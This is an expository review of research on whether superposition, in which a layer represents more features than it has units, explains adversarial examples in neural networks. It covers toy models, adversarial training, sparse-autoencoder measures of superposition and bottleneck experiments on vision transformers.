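In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that a random mixture of units seems as meaningful as a single unit, and that a change too small to see can mislead a network. They did not connect the two findings. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggested that superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, may connect them.

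A feature here is a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, that a layer represents as a direction in its activation space. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Using these extra directions causes interference, where one active feature makes others that overlap with it seem slightly active too. This interference is tolerable if the features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any one image.

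If a network represents more features than it has units, some units have to respond to several unrelated things, as seems to be true of the unit in *Feature Visualization* that responded to cats, foxes and cars. This could explain why single units are not special, but Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that units also mix meanings if the features are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the units. Superposition also doesn't explain why random directions looked coherent in 2013, since a random direction should mix many features too. It suggests that the directions of the features themselves are easier to interpret than single units or random directions.

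### Small overlaps that add up

Suppose that each feature i has a direction v_i of length 1 and an activation a_i. To read a target feature t, the next layer measures how far the activations extend along v_t, which gives

a_t + Σ_{i≠t} a_i·(v_i·v_t)

Interference is the sum of what other features add to the target feature's reading. Suppose the target is absent and overlaps with 100 other features by 0.1 each. If an ordinary photograph contains one of those features at its full activation of 1, the interference is 0.1. The network can remove it by subtracting 0.2 from the reading and setting negative results to zero.

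An attacker can instead nudge each of the 100 features by 0.05. Each nudge contributes only 0.005, but together they contribute

100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5

After the subtraction, the network still registers an activation of 0.3 for a feature that isn't there. If the nudges had random signs, their sum would typically be only about 0.05, and the subtraction would remove it.

The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, with features in place of pixels. Superposition would also explain the many small harmful weights as a side effect of storing extra features. More training data would not necessarily remove these weights, because the best solution for sparse features may still involve overlap.

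The overlap helps an attacker more when the limit applies to each feature than when it applies to the total length of the change. If no feature may change by more than 0.05, nudging only the target raises its reading by 0.05, while nudging all 101 features raises it by 0.55. If the total length is limited instead, the best attack is √(1 + 100 × 0.1²), or about 1.4, times as effective as nudging the target alone.

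### A network with known features

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a small network that compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h and then reconstructs it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The researchers therefore know every feature and can control the amount of superposition by changing S. With five features and two hidden units, a network trained with S = 0 stores the two most important features and ignores the rest. A network trained with S = 0.8 stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. A network trained with S = 0.9 stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

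The researchers measured superposition as the number of features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. The sum approximates the number of stored features because the network gives each one a direction of length about 1. They then attacked the networks with changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Gradient searches worked poorly when the features were very sparse, because nearly all the outputs were stuck at zero, so they instead calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and kept the most damaging one.

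Vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are convincing explanations that don't involve it.

### Casper's objections

Casper raised several objections to this result in February 2023. One was that it is only a correlation. A network that has to learn more features may be easier to attack because the attacker has more features to use, whether or not they overlap.

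Casper also criticized the "features per dimension" measure because, in some networks, doubling a layer's weights would quadruple it without changing how the network classifies anything. Another participant replied that this can't happen in the toy model, which uses the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, so doubling them would spoil the reconstruction. The participant added that Elhage and colleagues also had a measure for individual features that doesn't depend on the scale of the weights and broadly agrees with the first. Casper accepted the point about the toy model, and both agreed that the original measure does not carry over to other kinds of network.

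The objection Casper considered most important was about network shape. If narrow layers have more superposition, and superposition causes vulnerability, then deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones with the same performance and number of weights. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite in 2022. Davies replied that the hypothesis does not predict this, because two networks that learn the same features with the same number of units should have similar amounts of superposition. Casper answered that a narrow layer must carry more information per unit than a wide one to carry the same total amount of information about an image.

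The answer depends on whether each layer has to represent all the features or the features can be split between layers, which neither of them had measured. Depth also changes many other things about a network, so Huang and colleagues' result is at best indirect evidence against the hypothesis.

### Controlling superposition and robustness

Gorton and Lewis extended the toy experiments in August 2025, using 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks, varying the probability that a feature was present from 100% down to 10%. They attacked each network with a single gradient step, after adding a little noise to avoid the problem of outputs stuck at zero.

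The networks became more vulnerable as the features became sparser and superposition increased, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. The dip probably occurred because each feature in such a pair overlaps only with its opposite, and the overlap is negative, so ReLU removes the interference. The dip is also evidence against Casper's suggestion that the number of features alone explains vulnerability, because the networks in the dip had more features per dimension but were less vulnerable.

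Gorton and Lewis then tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition by training networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks had less superposition and were less vulnerable to attack than ordinarily trained ones. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had also briefly tried adversarial training, but they needed attacks with 80% of the input's length to eliminate superposition completely.

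The robust networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that robustness also depends on how the features are arranged.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connected these results with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi used the same toy model but made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones representing non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, which left fewer features to overlap. Ordinary training dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

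This is a plausible link between the two accounts, but the experiment's design made the result very likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so they determined almost all of an input's length. The attack was a tenth as long as the average input and could therefore be several times as large as any weak feature, so keeping the weak features would have done little to help the network.

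### Sparse autoencoders as a stand-in

Nobody knows the true features of an image classifier, so researchers cannot count them as they can in a toy model. Gorton and Lewis instead measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which learn a long list of directions and reconstruct a layer's activations by combining only a few of them. They reasoned that more superposition should make reconstruction harder, because there are more features to learn, more of them are active at once, and their directions are closer together.

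Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to activations from four stages of ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with different strengths of adversarial training. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. The researchers could think of no change that would lower the reconstruction error without reducing superposition.

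A robust network ignores some differences between images that a standard one detects, so its activations may be easier to reconstruct simply because they contain less information. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a later study of the language model GPT-2 Small, makes this explanation more plausible. Elimadi gave copies of the model further training, either ordinary or adversarial. The sparse autoencoder's error was 2.65% lower for the robust copy, but stronger adversarial training also concentrated the activations' variation in fewer directions. Activations that vary in fewer directions are generally easier to reconstruct, whether or not features overlap.

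Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained a different result with another measure. They also trained sparse autoencoders, but then calculated each learned feature's share p_i of the total activation and from these shares an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i·log p_i)

F is 100 if 100 features have equal shares of the activation, and close to 1 if one feature accounts for nearly all of it. Dividing F by the number of units gives the amount of superposition.

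Adversarial training sometimes raised F and sometimes lowered it. In small networks trained to distinguish two classes, F rose to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes it fell by up to 60%, and narrow networks lost features where wide ones gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers but rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues concluded that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while one without it has to drop some.

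The two ResNet results may be compatible, since Gorton and Lewis's networks had to learn 1000 classes and may have had little capacity to spare. But if a network can become more robust while its superposition increases, then reducing superposition is not the only way to make it robust. Both measures are also indirect, because they depend on how well the sparse autoencoder finds the network's features and do not measure the overlap itself. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link overlapping directions to vulnerability, but that it is not yet known how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks generally.

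### The missing causal test

In the toy model, researchers can increase superposition by making the features sparser and then see whether vulnerability rises. They cannot do this in an ordinary image classifier because they don't choose its features or know how to change only their overlap. Gorton and Lewis could therefore only make ResNet18 more robust and check whether superposition fell. Even if their measure is sound, adversarial training could reduce both vulnerability and superposition without one causing the other. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proposes, as a next step, testing for causation by forcing a network's features closer to perpendicular and checking whether the network becomes harder to attack.

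Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which first appeared in October 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They treated the classes as the features, because the weights of the last layer give each class's direction exactly. They inserted a bottleneck layer before the last layer, with so few units that the class directions had to overlap.

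They began with an artificial task. Each input contains some numbers for every class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. One can therefore recalculate the correct answer after any change. For a linear network with input weights W_e and class directions w, they proved that the best change for making class k overtake class j, given a limit on its length, is proportional to

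W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The changes found by a gradient search pointed almost exactly in this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This agreement alone is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula also holds in a linear network whose class directions don't overlap. Removing the overlap is a better test. When the bottleneck had as many units as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1000 attempts changed its answer without also changing the correct answer.

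The artificial task also helps answer Casper's objection about the number of features. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with eight classes and two bottleneck units, and 87.2% with ten classes and five units. The second network was more robust despite having more classes, so the number of classes can't explain the difference. It was less crowded, though the extra units may also have helped in other ways.

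The same experiments suggest that attacks transfer between networks because the networks arrange their class directions similarly. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs for different classes were correlated, which influences this arrangement. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged the directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% transferred.

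They then added bottlenecks to vision transformers trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For each successful attack, they measured how it changed the scores of the eight classes other than the original and the new one. They compared these changes with those predicted from the overlap between the class directions.

| Bottleneck units | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correlation with the prediction |
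|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

*No pixel value could change by more than 2/255. Figures are averages over five networks.*

The high correlations show that overlap influences which other classes an attack affects. In one example, a change that made the network classify a truck as a car also raised the "ship" score and lowered the "horse" score. With two units, such side effects are almost unavoidable, because all ten scores depend on the same two numbers.

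But the overlap had little effect on whether the attacks succeeded. Widening the bottleneck from two units to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, yet accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. It fell as a share of ordinary accuracy, from about 20% to 15%. If overlapping class directions were the main cause of vulnerability in these networks, we would expect a large improvement. Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue that low capacity alone does not explain the vulnerability, since accuracy on blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs fell along with ordinary accuracy as the bottleneck narrowed. They claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

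The hypothesis could still be right about earlier layers, whose features the bottleneck does not control. In AlexNet, one would expect to find superposition in those layers, because the last hidden layer has 4096 units for only 1000 classes and the class directions don't have to overlap.

### Reading a noisy image

If superposition causes the noise in optimized images, that noise is a mixture of many features that the network uses for other purposes. Gorton and Lewis argue that adversarial changes look noisy because an attack activates many features that share only their overlap with the target. An image optimized for "starfish" might contain faint traces of feathers, fabric and lettering, each of which raises the score slightly because it overlaps with the starfish feature in the network. Each trace reflects something the network has learned, but someone looking for a starfish in them would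 misread the image.

Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, argue that many of the faint patterns are real evidence for the class. Transfer to a second network can't easily distinguish the two accounts, because networks trained on similar data may also arrange their features similarly. The experiment with moved labels by Ilyas and colleagues is more informative. If the changes had contained only unrelated features, a new network would have learned to associate those features with the class, which would not have helped it recognize ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the changes contain interfering combinations of useful features, but this doesn't explain why the combinations should help with the correct class.

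A noisy image may well contain both kinds of pattern. In the example with 100 overlapping features and a limit on total length, half of the best attack's effect comes from changing the target feature itself, which would be real evidence for the target, and half comes from the other 100, which would be interference.

Searching for images that excite a feature's direction, instead of a single unit, could separate cats from cars when one unit responds to both. The noise might remain, because other features would still overlap with that direction. A sparse autoencoder might help interpret the noise by listing the features that the image activates. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the list should include many weakly active features that overlap with the target feature.

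Gorton and Lewis found a similar pattern in the last stage of ResNet18. Ordinary photographs activated 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, photographs altered by a one-step attack activated 128, and photographs altered by a many-step attack activated 351. However, a sparse autoencoder fitted to ordinary photographs may need more features to reconstruct any unfamiliar input. The one-step attack is a useful comparison here, and random changes of the same size would be another.
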